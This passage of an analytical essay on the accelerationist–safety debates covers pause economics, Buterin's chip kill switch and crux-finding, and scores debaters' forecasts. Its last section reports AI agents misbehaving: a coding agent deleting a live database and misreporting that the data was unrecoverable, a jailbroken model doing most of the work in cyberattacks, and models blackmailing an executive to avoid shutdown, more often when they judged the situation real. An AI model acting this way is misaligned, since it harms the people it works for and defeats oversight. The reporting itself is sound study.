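| Faster than exponential, after a pause in which the follower catches up | 1.8 | 6.4 | 1.6 times |

Verdon's remedy works in the first row, where competitors keep pace, but in the second, acceleration produces the monopoly he fears. The third row provides the strongest argument for a delay, because a pause before the fastest growth begins gives others time to copy what the leader knows. Nobody has shown that AI will follow this equation, and shortages of chips and electricity would limit real growth. But accelerationists who expect AI to improve itself quickly can't also assume that smaller rivals will keep up.

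The third row holds only if the leader stops too. If a government halts everyone except its own laboratory, or one country cheats, the delay increases the lead it was supposed to reduce. In those cases, who gets an exemption matters more than whether the pause lasts two years or four.

Buterin had tried to address this in a 2025 proposal for cutting the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. He would consider such a cut if making companies legally liable for harm proved too weak. Large AI chips, but not consumer ones, would contain a component that stops them unless three international bodies all sign a message every week. The same message would work for every chip, so the signers could not keep one company running while shutting down its competitors.

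This answers much of Verdon's objection, since the switch can only stop everyone and can't be used to favour one side. But all three signatures are necessary, so any one of the bodies could still threaten to turn off the world's data centres unless it got something in return. A country that made its own chips could also leave the component out.

### Who should have the chips?

Buterin and Verdon spent about 18 minutes discussing open source, open hardware and AI that runs on people's own machines, and both favor all three. Verdon sees a personal AI as protection against manipulation, as he had said after debating Leahy. Buterin has similar reasons for wanting hardware that people can inspect.

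Buterin also named two risks in the debate. One is proliferation, in which a very powerful technology reaches people who use it to cause a catastrophe. The other is permanent authoritarian control, which according to Coinlive is the one that keeps him awake at night. Spreading the hardware helps against authoritarian control, because people who can run a good model at home don't have to send every question to a company that might log it or a state that might read it. But it makes proliferation worse, because officials can't withdraw a model from a million homes.

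Cheap, efficient hardware would also undermine Buterin's emergency switch, which exempts consumer chips. If the switch cut computing power by 99%, chips 100 times as efficient would cancel the cut, and Verdon is aiming for 10,000 times as efficient. If Verdon's company succeeds, Buterin will have to choose between controlling ordinary people's machines and giving up the switch.

Buterin can fairly reply that control over chips was always going to be temporary, so people should use it while it lasts to build defences that need no controller. That makes his four years look more urgent. Verdon can reply that a control that works for only a few years will tempt governments to extend it to consumer chips, as Buterin warned when he described pauses to Wiblin.

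Open software alone doesn't spread power far. *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?* points out that only a few organisations can afford the tens of thousands of processors needed to train a leading model, and that blockchains don't change this. Crypto projects often allocate votes by how many tokens people hold, so the AI companies being supervised could buy the votes. The article presents these as e/acc objections, but they would also apply to Verdon's hopes for open models until his efficient chips exist.

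Later in the year Buterin supported an arrangement between keeping a model secret and releasing it to everyone. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he wants to split model weights as well as widen access to open ones. The simplest split replaces each weight with two numbers that add up to it. A weight of 0.7 might become 5.2, held by one organisation, and −4.5, held by another. Pieces chosen at random from a large enough range reveal nothing useful alone, and both holders must agree before anyone can run the model. Calculating with split numbers is slow, and the holders could secretly work together. Still, splitting the weights would protect against both a thief and a single ambitious owner, which neither secrecy nor full release does.

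### Agents with wallets

The longest chapter was about autonomous agents and artificial life, and it led into a discussion of crypto as a "trust layer" between people and AI. Crypto is relevant to autonomous agents because banks check who owns an account, while any person or program with the right secret key can spend cryptocurrency. An AI agent could therefore earn money, rent a server and keep itself running without an owner.

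Verdon is not worried about machines that have no tie to people, and he trusts customers to restrain them. Buterin wants people to remain in charge, and asked Wiblin whether humans would end up as characters in somebody else's video game. Both men support making humans more capable, but they disagree about people who refuse enhancement. Verdon accepts that those people will die out, while Buterin's d/acc is meant to protect people who are weaker than their neighbours.

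Blockchains could help people and agents deal honestly with each other. For instance, a contract might release payment only when an agent proves that it ran the agreed program. But a wallet works just as well for an agent that earns its money through fraud, and Verdon's market can't cut off the income of an AI whose victims don't know they are paying it. Buterin's interest in crypto doesn't solve this problem either.

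By the time they reached closing arguments, about two and a half minutes were left.

### The same fear at different speeds

Verdon and Buterin both wanted advanced AI to exist, and neither trusted a single company or government with it. They wanted roughly the same thing from open hardware, so they could discuss it for a quarter of an hour.

Verdon and Buterin disagreed about how fast AI should develop because they expect power to concentrate in different ways. Verdon mainly fears the authority that would enforce a slowdown. Buterin fears that authority too, but he also fears the company that wins the race, and going faster would not protect against that. Another reason he favors caution is proliferation, which would be dangerous even if power were spread evenly.

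Buterin has since moved further towards supporting a slowdown. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Francis, 2026) reported that in November he backed slowing the race to build AI data centres. Later that month, in *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) criticised the blogger Scott Alexander for defending "Plan C", in which AI companies that care about safety race ahead, build the most dangerous systems before anyone else and use their lead to make them safe. Buterin thought this amounted to the same thing as the openly domineering plans of other American technologists, since both trust the good guys to get there first.

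Buterin wants several institutions to check one another. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) lists open models, widely shared defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight among his proposals. Verdon would welcome the open models and probably object to the oversight. Buterin claimed only medium confidence in any of these proposals, and wrote that anyone with more than medium confidence about where AI is going is "totally crazy".

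## On which questions do the two sides really disagree?

The blogger Daniel Miessler enjoyed the August 2023 debate between Hotz and Yudkowsky, but it also frustrated him. In *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, Miessler (2023) complained that people who debate AI safety never isolate a disagreement and instead keep restating their positions in dozens of ways. He wanted them to find one disagreement, give their positions on it, listen to the rebuttal and decide whether that settled the matter before moving on.

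Isolating a disagreement helps only if it is a crux, a point on which changing your mind would change your conclusion. One test is to ask whether a speaker who conceded the point would still want the same policy. For example, Yudkowsky said his case did not depend on foom, so he would still have wanted to stop AI even if Hotz had won that argument.

The recurring disagreements are about facts, values and strategy, though some that look like one kind turn out to be another.

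### Disputed facts

| Question | Accelerationist argument | Safety argument |
|---|---|---|
| Can self-improvement outrun human response? | Better AI needs chips, experiments and time in the real world. These keep progress slow enough for people to notice problems and fix them. So people can correct AI as they go. | AI that does AI research speeds up that research. The speed-up outweighs the growing difficulty of the work, while laws take years. So AI gets out of control before people respond. |
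| Does intelligence bring good goals? | Cleverer creatures have richer goals. A mind that improves itself will improve its goals too. So a superintelligence won't pursue anything worthless. | A program can search for ways to reach any goal. It can become cleverer and keep the same goal. So a superintelligence may pursue something worthless. |
| Does AI favour attack or defence? | Defenders can use the same AI as attackers, and there are more defenders. So spreading AI makes people safer. | An attacker needs to succeed only once, and some attacks cost far less than the defence. So spreading AI makes catastrophe more likely. |

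The safety argument about self-improvement depends most on the claim that AI will speed up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of further progress. Researchers measure the returns to research effort with a number, r, and progress keeps accelerating only if r is above 1. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) cites an estimate with a 90% interval from 0.727 to 2.094, so r could be above or below 1. Under a log-normal distribution matching that interval, which the paper uses for illustration, the chance that r is above 1 is about 74%.

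Even someone who knew that r was above 1 would not know when the explosion would come. In the paper's simplest version, the wait is 1 / ((r − 1)g), where g is the current growth rate. If g is 100% a year, the wait is two years when r is 1.5 and a hundred years when r is 1.01. A safety advocate who correctly predicted an explosion could therefore still misjudge its date by almost a century.

Verdon's position depends on how fast AI advances, because his plan to correct AI through many layers of feedback fails if nobody can respond in time. Speed also matters to most people with less extreme views than Yudkowsky's. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely it is that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to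 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt.

The accelerationist argument depends most on the claim that people fix the problems they notice. FRI's forecasters disagreed about this, and some expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before a much bigger disaster. This was also Miessler's main hope, since he otherwise thought Yudkowsky was probably right. He imagined an AI agent renting a swarm of drones for $38,000 to kill an activist in Trafalgar Square, followed by dozens of copycat attacks and a rush of new laws. Such early failures would not help against an AI clever enough to behave well until it could win.

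Whether AI favours attack or defence depends on the type of attack. A defence that stops 99.9% of 10,000 attempts lets ten through, which would be an excellent result against fraud but disastrous against engineered plagues. The answer is central to decisions about open weights, but much less important to decisions about building superintelligence. Leahy would still fear AI systems with goals of their own even if he learned that AI favours defence. Learning that AI favours attack might not change Hotz's mind either, because he said he would rather die than live under a tyranny.

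### Would a superintelligence get bored?

In spring 2026, a few weeks after the attacks on Altman's house, Liron Shapira spent an hour looking for cruxes with an accelerationist who posts as Lumpenspace. Shapira, in *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, gave his p(doom) as about 50% by 2050. Lumpenspace gave two figures. He thought there was almost no chance of a universe without value, but perhaps a 30% chance of one without biological humans, within about two generations. He did not mind being "superseded" and hoped it would not take too long. (He also said that he didn't care much about Verdon's thermodynamics and was on "Team Intelligence".)

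His confidence came from rejecting the orthogonality thesis. He compared a thermostat, simple animals and people, and argued that goals become more varied and easier to revise as intelligence grows. He said safety advocates imagine something "godlike in terms of means and insect-like in terms of ends". In his view, a superintelligence would never fill the universe with paperclips because that would be boring.

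Shapira asked where the boredom would come from if nobody had programmed it in. Lumpenspace first said that a superhuman agent with such a fixed goal would not exist. He later granted that an agent could have uninteresting goals, but said that rivals that wanted intelligence for its own sake would outcompete it. This was a big concession, because the orthogonality thesis is only the claim that such a mind is possible. He had more or less accepted the thesis and was now predicting which minds would win.

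That prediction depends on minds that value intelligence for itself outcompeting those that value it as a means. Shapira answered this well by saying that even if all he wanted was a billion-dollar mansion, he would turn himself into a better businessman than Jeff Bezos. An AI that wants paperclips has just as much reason to become clever. It may even have an advantage, since it would spend no effort on thoughts that don't help it win.

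Lumpenspace's best evidence was contraception. Evolution gave people a desire for sex because sex led to children, and people have kept the desire while avoiding the children. He is right that a means can become an end and that goals can change. But if someone had designed people to have children, contraception would defeat the purpose. Safety advocates worry that AI companies could similarly train a system to be helpful and get one that pursues something else.

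The two men also spent ten minutes on whether a superintelligence could secretly build microscopic robots and kill everyone at once, though losing this argument would not have changed either man's conclusion. Lumpenspace objected that the robots would be too small to store everybody's location and that a billion of them would overload the radio spectrum. But he kept saying that these limits would not save humanity, which could die in other ways. Shapira said a superintelligence could take over using the internet and the technology of 2026.

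In the last few minutes they did find a crux. Lumpenspace said that an agent's goals change as it improves itself, and Shapira said that it can improve and keep the same goals. Shapira asked what would change either of their minds, and Lumpenspace replied that Shapira was "very much socially stuck". Neither man suggested a test, but researchers could test a weak version of the question by giving a model a goal, making it more capable and checking whether it still pursues that goal.

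### Do people have to be there?

Their estimates of the probability that biological humanity will end were not wildly different, at 50% and 30%, although Shapira's was for an earlier date. They reached opposite conclusions because they value different things.

The accelerationist argument starts from the premise that intelligence, complexity or growth is good in itself. Machines can have more of these than people can, so a world of machines could be better than a world of people. The safety argument starts from the premise that a good future contains people, or at least minds that care about similar things. Most goals a machine could have would lead to a future without them, so losing control to machines would probably be a catastrophe, however complex the result. Each argument depends mainly on its first premise, which no experiment can test.

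Shapira and Lumpenspace really disagree about whether a future can be fine if people today would judge it to be bad. When Shapira asked about such a future, Lumpenspace said it would be fine. He argued that Australopithecus, an early relative of humans, would have been terrified by a modern city, and he was glad that it had not managed to "align us". They don't disagree about biology itself. Shapira calls himself a transhumanist and would be happy with digital descendants of the right sort, but he complained that people who say this often end up endorsing whatever conquers everything. Lumpenspace has limits too, since he sees no value in paperclips.

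This argument would justify any outcome, because whatever takes over will be glad that it did. Even a paperclip-making AI would be glad that humans had failed to stop it.

The e/acc founders also rely on a factual claim here. They wrote in their 2022 notes that there is no need to worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligence, because conscious minds would have an evolutionary advantage. Neither side has much evidence about this. If the claim is false, the future the founders welcome might contain nobody to enjoy it, so even someone who doesn't care whether minds are biological would have a reason to slow down.

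After *Forbes* unmasked Verdon, Yudkowsky remarked that he and Verdon did not seem to disagree about which actions would cause which outcomes, and that he wasn't sure what they would debate. That may be true of some e/acc leaders, but not of Andreessen or Hotz. Andreessen thinks AI will be good for people, and Hotz wants it to protect him. Either would probably change his mind if shown that AI would kill people.

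### Disputed strategy

| Question | Accelerationist argument | Safety argument |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the burden of proof? | New technology has usually made life better, and AI is a new technology. People who want to stop it should prove that it is dangerous. So development should continue until they do. | A mistake with superintelligence could be permanent. People who put everyone at risk should prove that the risk is acceptable. So development should stop until they do. |
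| Are states or competition the greater danger? | Limiting AI takes an authority that can stop everyone, and such an authority will abuse its power. So the limits are worse than the risk. | Competing companies cut corners, and the winner of a race could end up with all the power. So a race is worse than the limits. |
| Can rivals coordinate? | Whoever breaks an agreement gains an enormous advantage and can hide the cheating. So only honest countries would stop. | Nobody gains from a race that kills everyone, and big data centres are hard to hide. So countries can agree to stop. |

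The accelerationist claim about the burden of proof depends on treating AI as one more technology. Safety advocates compare it to the arrival of a smarter species, which has often gone badly for other species. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of a 2024 study, one commenter argued that anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why the future will be different. Another replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that having the harder case to make does not excuse a weak argument.

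Each side also assumes that the outcome it expects is the default. Verdon demands a probability for every step to disaster, and multiplying these makes extinction look unlikely. But if survival requires five independent things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the same arithmetic gives people only a 33% chance of surviving. Both calculations are valid, so the choice of default largely decides who wins the debate.

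On states and competition, accelerationists assume that any limit on AI needs an authority strong enough to stop everyone. That is doubtful, at least until cheaper hardware arrives, because few firms make advanced chips, as Verdon himself has remarked. Accelerationists also assume that rapid AI progress protects people from the state. FRI's panel expected roughly two of the world's ten largest economies to be authoritarian in 2040, as now. But if AI progresses rapidly, the median expert saw about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among them would become authoritarian. Some panellists argued that rapid progress would give governments better tools for surveillance and repression.

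A delay doesn't have to put one authority in charge of AI. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, make the labs more open and spread power across more companies and countries. This partly answers the accelerationists' fear of centralized control, but with more developers, more parties would have to keep the agreement.

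Whether rivals would keep an agreement not to race depends largely on how dangerous they think AI is. In the prisoner's dilemma that Hotz and Yudkowsky discussed, with racing as defection, two rivals who hold back get 3 each and a lone racer gets 5. If any race also has a chance p of ending in disaster, which leaves everyone with nothing, a lone racer can expect 5(1 − p). That is less than 3 if p is above 40%, so each rival then does better by holding back as long as the other does. But if either expects the other to race, it still does better by racing. The rivals therefore have to believe in the danger and be able to check on each other, which makes the disagreement about coordination largely one about p(doom).

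### When is a delay worth its cost?

Someone willing to put numbers on both sides does not need a burden of proof. Let p be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if companies build it now, and suppose that a five-year delay would remove a fraction f of that risk. The delay costs C lives that AI would have saved. Let S be the number of people whose survival counts. Building now leaves S people alive with probability 1 − p, while waiting leaves S − C people alive with probability 1 − p + fp. The two choices are equally good when

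p = C / (fS + (1 − f)C),

and waiting is better if p is higher than that.

Suppose the five-year delay removes a tenth of the risk. The modest estimate used earlier, that speed would save 10 million lives a year, makes C 50 million. An optimist who expects superintelligence to prevent nearly all deaths would say 60 million a year, which makes C 300 million. Suppose also that 100 billion more people, besides the 8 billion alive now, will live later if humanity survives. The table gives the p(doom) above which the delay is worth it.

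| Weight on each future person, compared with someone alive now | AI saves 10 million lives a year | AI saves 60 million lives a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 28% |
| 1% | 5.3% | 26% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 14% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 2.7% |

Someone with a p(doom) of 10% should want the delay if AI's benefits are modest, even if future generations count for nothing. If AI would save 60 million lives a year, the same person should want the delay only if each future person counts more than about 19% as much as a living one. Two people can therefore agree on p(doom) and still disagree about delay. Shapira, whose p(doom) is 50%, should want the delay on every line of the table, while someone at 0.1% should want it on none. But if a trillion people could live later and each counted fully, the threshold for modest benefits would fall to 0.05%, and even the person at 0.1% should want the delay.

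Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considered the view that only people alive now matter. He compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and concluded that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In his simplest model, someone with 40 years left who could gain a life expectancy of 1,400 years should accept a risk of up to 97%, because 40 is about 3% of 1,400. Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, found this sort of accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. By the same arithmetic, it would be acceptable to kill 97% of people today so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would reject. In the version of the paper he posted for discussion, Bostrom cautioned that he had set aside the view that aims to minimise the risk of extinction.

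The least certain number in the example is f, the share of the risk that the delay removes, though debaters argue far more often about p(doom). With modest benefits and no weight on future people, the threshold falls from 5.9% to 1.2% if the delay removes half of the risk, and rises to 39% if it removes a hundredth.

Some recent models estimate what a delay would achieve. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a one-month pause at the start of a rapid takeoff cuts the cumulative hazard by 0.117, enough to raise a 50% chance of survival to 56%. The reduction is 0.255 if the lab moves its research computing into safety work during the pause. But in this model an ordinary pause does more harm than good after about 16 months, because people remain exposed to an already dangerous model and there is less left to learn about it. Slowing down may also delay arrival less than people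 expect. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a lab that halves its research share from 50% to 25% delays arrival only from 18 months to 22.1, because it reaches the later stages with more computing power.

These figures come from assumptions about how quickly safety research progresses, so they can't settle the dispute, but they do show that a pause could be valuable in one month and harmful in another. Bostrom prefers a late pause and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* favours an early one, and someone could hold either view at any p(doom). In the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. *Risk Ceilings* allows that a late pause could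 be better if safety researchers learn much more from stronger models.

### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

In April and May 2023, FRI tried something close to Miessler's remedy. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The sceptics were forecasters, and FRI did not recruit them as e/acc members. Nine were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events, and two were experts in relevant fields. Open Philanthropy staff and others connected to effective altruism recommended the worried group. Open Philanthropy also paid for the project.

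Participants debated online and had one-to-one calls with members of the other group every two weeks. In these calls they had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They and the researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly checkable by 2030, and the participants made forecasts on the best of them. Both groups could describe the other's arguments well by the end, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for what happened next.

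The sceptics and the worried group hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse with no recovery, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their forecasts said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI. In an earlier and larger tournament, four months of discussion also failed to move either side much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

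One of the best cruxes was whether, by 2030, evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The worried group's median probability was 25%, and the sceptics' was 1%. If evaluators did find this, the median sceptic's p(doom) would rise from 0.1% to 1%. But the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap in p(doom) between typical members of the two groups only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

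No question did better partly because some forecasts were very low. Someone whose p(doom) is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising it to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. A sceptic who thought a larger change was likely would already have a higher forecast.

The groups also needed different evidence to change their estimates. The median sceptic's p(doom) would be 0.75% if new technologies capable of killing everyone looked likely and 0.19% if they didn't, while the worried median would be 25% either way. If respected alignment researchers changed their minds, the worried median would be 6%, compared with 32% if they didn't, and the sceptics would not move. The sceptics would pay more attention if other superforecasters changed their minds. Both groups were waiting to see what people they already trusted would think. That can be sensible, but it makes a debate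 with an outsider much less likely to persuade them.

The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people miserable within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force in the world by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly.

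The sceptics gave low forecasts of AI risk, but this did not make them accelerationists. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them wrote. Another participant thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. Their policy views did not depend on the size of p(doom), so a safety advocate seeking their support for precautions would have wasted time arguing for a higher number.

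A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the result was bad news for the worried side, because its argument had failed to persuade smart people with good forecasting records. That failure is some evidence against the argument. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk, so we can't use good records to decide whose p(doom) to trust.

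Larger surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) have since tracked experts' and superforecasters' views on a different question, how much AI will change society by 2040. FRI did not choose its broad panel of experts for being worried about AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average forecast on a ten-level scale rose from 7.86 to 8.06 between summer 2025 and spring 2026, while the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups halved in those nine months, during which AI improved quickly and participants did not have to summarise each other's views.

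## Which claims made in the debates have since been tested?

Neither side can yet test its main claim, because nobody has built a superintelligence. But speakers on both sides made narrower claims about computing power, mathematics and chatbots, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on many of them.

| Claim | Speaker | Date | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world's computing power doubles about every four years | Hotz | August 2023 | The computing power of AI chips has doubled in under a year | Failed |
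| Formal languages such as Lean are little used because searching for programs is harder in them, not because of human limits | Hotz | August 2023 | AI has written Lean-checked proofs of major theorems | Failed |
| Even a superintelligence could not crack AES keys | Hotz | August 2023 | Weaknesses announced in December 2026 name no algorithm | Untested |
| No superintelligence within ten years | Hotz | August 2023 | The ten years end in 2033 | Untested |
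| Language models' answers to ethical questions are reassuring | Andreessen | June 2023 | In a 2025 simulation, models resorted to blackmail while acknowledging that it was unethical | Failed in that simulation |
| 5% chance of doom by GPT-5 | Unnamed speaker on Shapira's X Space | September 2023 | GPT-5 came out in 2025 without a catastrophe | Untested, since one outcome can't score a 5% forecast |
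| AI will program expertly in every major language by 2028 | Quintin Pope | October 2023 | An OpenAI system solved every problem at a world programming final in 2025 | Held so far |
| Alignment is basically solved | Pope | October 2023 | Models entered real systems during tests in 2026 | Failed |
| Little separates a capable chatbot from a dangerous agent | Shapira | December 2023 | In 2025 an agent deleted a live database, and hackers had a model do most of the work in a series of attacks | Held for limited damage |
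| AI research by AI will run out of control | Safety advocates | 2023 | AI leads a growing share of research, under supervision | Untested |

### Hotz's 64 years

The day after debating Yudkowsky, Hotz compared the computing power of machines and people on his blog, geohot. He estimated that all the world's machines had 2 zettaflops (a zettaflop is 10²¹ calculations a second) and all its people had 160,000. The world was adding about 0.5 zettaflops a year, so he assumed that the machine total would double every four years. Machines would need about 16 doublings to close the 80,000-fold gap, which would take 64 years, until 2087. He expected the rise of thinking machines to be "slow and predictable".

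Hotz's own figures imply faster growth. Starting with a total of 2 and adding 0.5 each year doubles the total in four years only if production stays flat, but he assumed that production would grow in step with the total. The total would then grow 25% a year and double every 3.1 years, so 16 doublings would take about 50 years.

The bigger error was the growth rate. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, doubling roughly every ten months. At that rate, 16 doublings take just over 13 years and end in late 2036. The computing power of other computers is growing more slowly, but AI chips will soon make up most of the total if their growth continues at this rate. Shortages of chips or electricity could prevent that.

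The figure of 160,000 zettaflops for all of humanity works out to 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second for each of 8 billion brains, and nobody knows whether that is right. If the true figure is ten times lower, machines need 3.3 fewer doublings to catch up, which shortens the wait by 13 years at Hotz's pace and by less than three at the faster one.

Measuring only raw computing power also leaves out improvements in algorithms. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, so a job that needs 600 chips one year needs 100 the next. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. If the trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency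 both continued and their effects multiplied, the combined gain would be about 14-fold a year, enough to close Hotz's gap in a little over four years. This calculation is too crude to use as a forecast, but it shows how unreliable his 64-year figure is.

Hotz also assumed that people work with each other about as well as machines do. Yudkowsky objected during the debate that people pool their thinking badly. If he is right, machines could overtake people well before they match humanity's total computing power. By Hotz's count, machines are still far behind humanity on that measure, but AI already proves major theorems, so the date of parity matters less than Hotz thought.

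Progress hasn't been very predictable either. Dwarkesh Patel, who moderated the debate, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because of how fast it advanced in mathematics. Others still expect slower progress. The researcher Ege Erdil told Patel later that month that his median date for full automation was 2040.

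### Formal proofs and secret keys

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Hotz argued on geohot that people rarely use such languages because finding a working program is harder in them, and that this difficulty has nothing to do with human limitations. If he is right, machines should also struggle to write programs in these languages.

AI systems have struggled less with mathematical proof than that claim implies. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, solved three of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, including one that only five contestants solved. People had to translate the problems into Lean first. AI has since written Lean-checked proofs of major theorems. Automatic checking helps a lot, because a system can practise on millions of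 problems and learn from each attempt without a person marking it.

Hotz had also argued that anyone who writes no bugs is coding too slowly and will lose to competitors. That argument would be weaker if proofs were easy to produce. But a proof covers only the properties somebody chose to prove, so a program proven never to crash could still do the wrong thing.

He thought the crux of his debate with Yudkowsky was whether AIs would look like formal systems or inscrutable tables of numbers, and he expected the tables to last more or less forever. He has been right so far. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. But an inscrutable AI can still write a readable program to bargain for it, so inscrutability doesn't show that AIs could never trust each other, as he argued.

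Nobody can yet tell whether Hotz's claim about AES, a standard method of scrambling data with a secret key, is right. The shortest AES keys have 128 binary digits, so there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. If every machine in Hotz's estimate tested one key with each calculation, trying them all would take more than 5 billion years. To break AES, an AI would therefore have to find a mathematical flaw in it.

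On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement shows that AI can find flaws in ciphers that experts had trusted. The companies did not name the algorithms, so AES may or may not be among them, and Hotz could still be right about AES.

He argued that since a superintelligence can't crack AES, people should expect other searches, such as designing microscopic robots, to stay hard for it too. That doesn't follow, even if he is right about AES. The designers of AES made sure that a nearly correct key gives no hint of the right one, whereas in many natural problems a nearly correct answer helps find a better one. In a December 2023 interview, *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*, Shapira cited protein folding as a hard search that AI had handled well. Designing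 microscopic robots might turn out to be more like protein folding or more like cracking a cipher, and the difficulty of cracking AES doesn't show which.

### The 5% forecast

Shapira's X Space with the e/acc regulars included a discussion called "The 5% Probability of Doom by GPT-5", which began about a minute after Verdon joined. Shapira's chapter list does not identify who held that view. It could plausibly have been Shapira himself, because he said in December of that year that GPT-5 might reach the danger level, but Verdon or someone else could have offered the number.

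OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, as the programmer Simon Willison reported on the 7th, and it did not destroy the world. Anyone who had predicted that it probably would was wrong, but a 5% chance of disaster still means no disaster 19 times out of 20. If you had found two forecasters equally credible beforehand, one at 5% and one at 0.1%, you should now trust the second only slightly more, at about 51 to 49, because they gave 95% and 99.9% to what actually happened.

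A good outcome also doesn't show that the risk was worth taking. The day before Willison's article, Häggström (2025) compared releasing GPT-5 to a taxi driver's offer to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. If the taxi lands safely, the passengers still learn very little about whether the driver's judgement was sound.

Shapira's forecasts have moved a little. In December 2023 he gave a 50% chance of doom by 2040, and he told the hosts of *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!* much the same in 2025. In his spring 2026 debate with Lumpenspace, he had moved the date to 2050. Spread evenly over the years, the first forecast implies a risk of about 4.2% a year and the last about 2.8%. The change may be rounding, since he had called 50% a ballpark figure that could mean anything from 10% to 90%. *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, also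 from 2026, puts the chance of foom at only 10%, so most of the doom he now expects would happen without it.

### From chatbots to break-ins

In 2023 Shapira argued that a chatbot good enough at finding ways to reach goals would need only a few sentences of instruction to end the world. He thought GPT-4 was safe because it wasn't capable enough. He pointed out that nobody could get it to write a script that would set up a website, make money and send the money back.

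Companies have since turned chatbots into agents that work on their own for long periods, and some of these agents have done damage. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database after its user had told it to make no changes, then wrongly said the data was unrecoverable. That November Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that a few of the attacks succeeded. The hackers tricked Claude by presenting the work as defensive testing, and Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of it. In 2026 models also entered real systems during tests.

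In each of these cases, the AI was still working on a task that people had set. The cases therefore fall short of the rogue *Minecraft* player that one viewer of Verdon's debate with Leahy would have taken as a signal to slow down. They are good evidence that an AI can pursue a goal past the limits its makers intended, but much weaker evidence that it would choose a goal of its own.

A simulation is more troubling because some models noted in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and did it anyway. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies access to email at fictional firms. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and many of the models threatened to expose him. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and no real person was involved.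 Still, Andreessen had told Sam Harris that language models' ethical answers reassured him, and in this test recognising that an action was unethical did not always stop a model from taking it.

These cases also count against the argument of Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who debated Shapira on X in October 2023. Pope was not an accelerationist leader, but he made the optimists' technical case better than most of them did. In *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, he said alignment had been "basically solved" by training models on human examples and then on human ratings of the models' answers. He compared alignment to car suspension, which engineers know how to keep improving even though a suspension from the 1960s would fail in a modern sports car.

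The claim that this was "solved" has held up badly, since that training did not prevent any of this behaviour. Engineers may still keep improving their methods, as the comparison with suspension suggests, but they will need tests that models can't recognise. In Anthropic's simulation, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which its output described the situation as real, and in 6.5% of those in which its output described it as a test.

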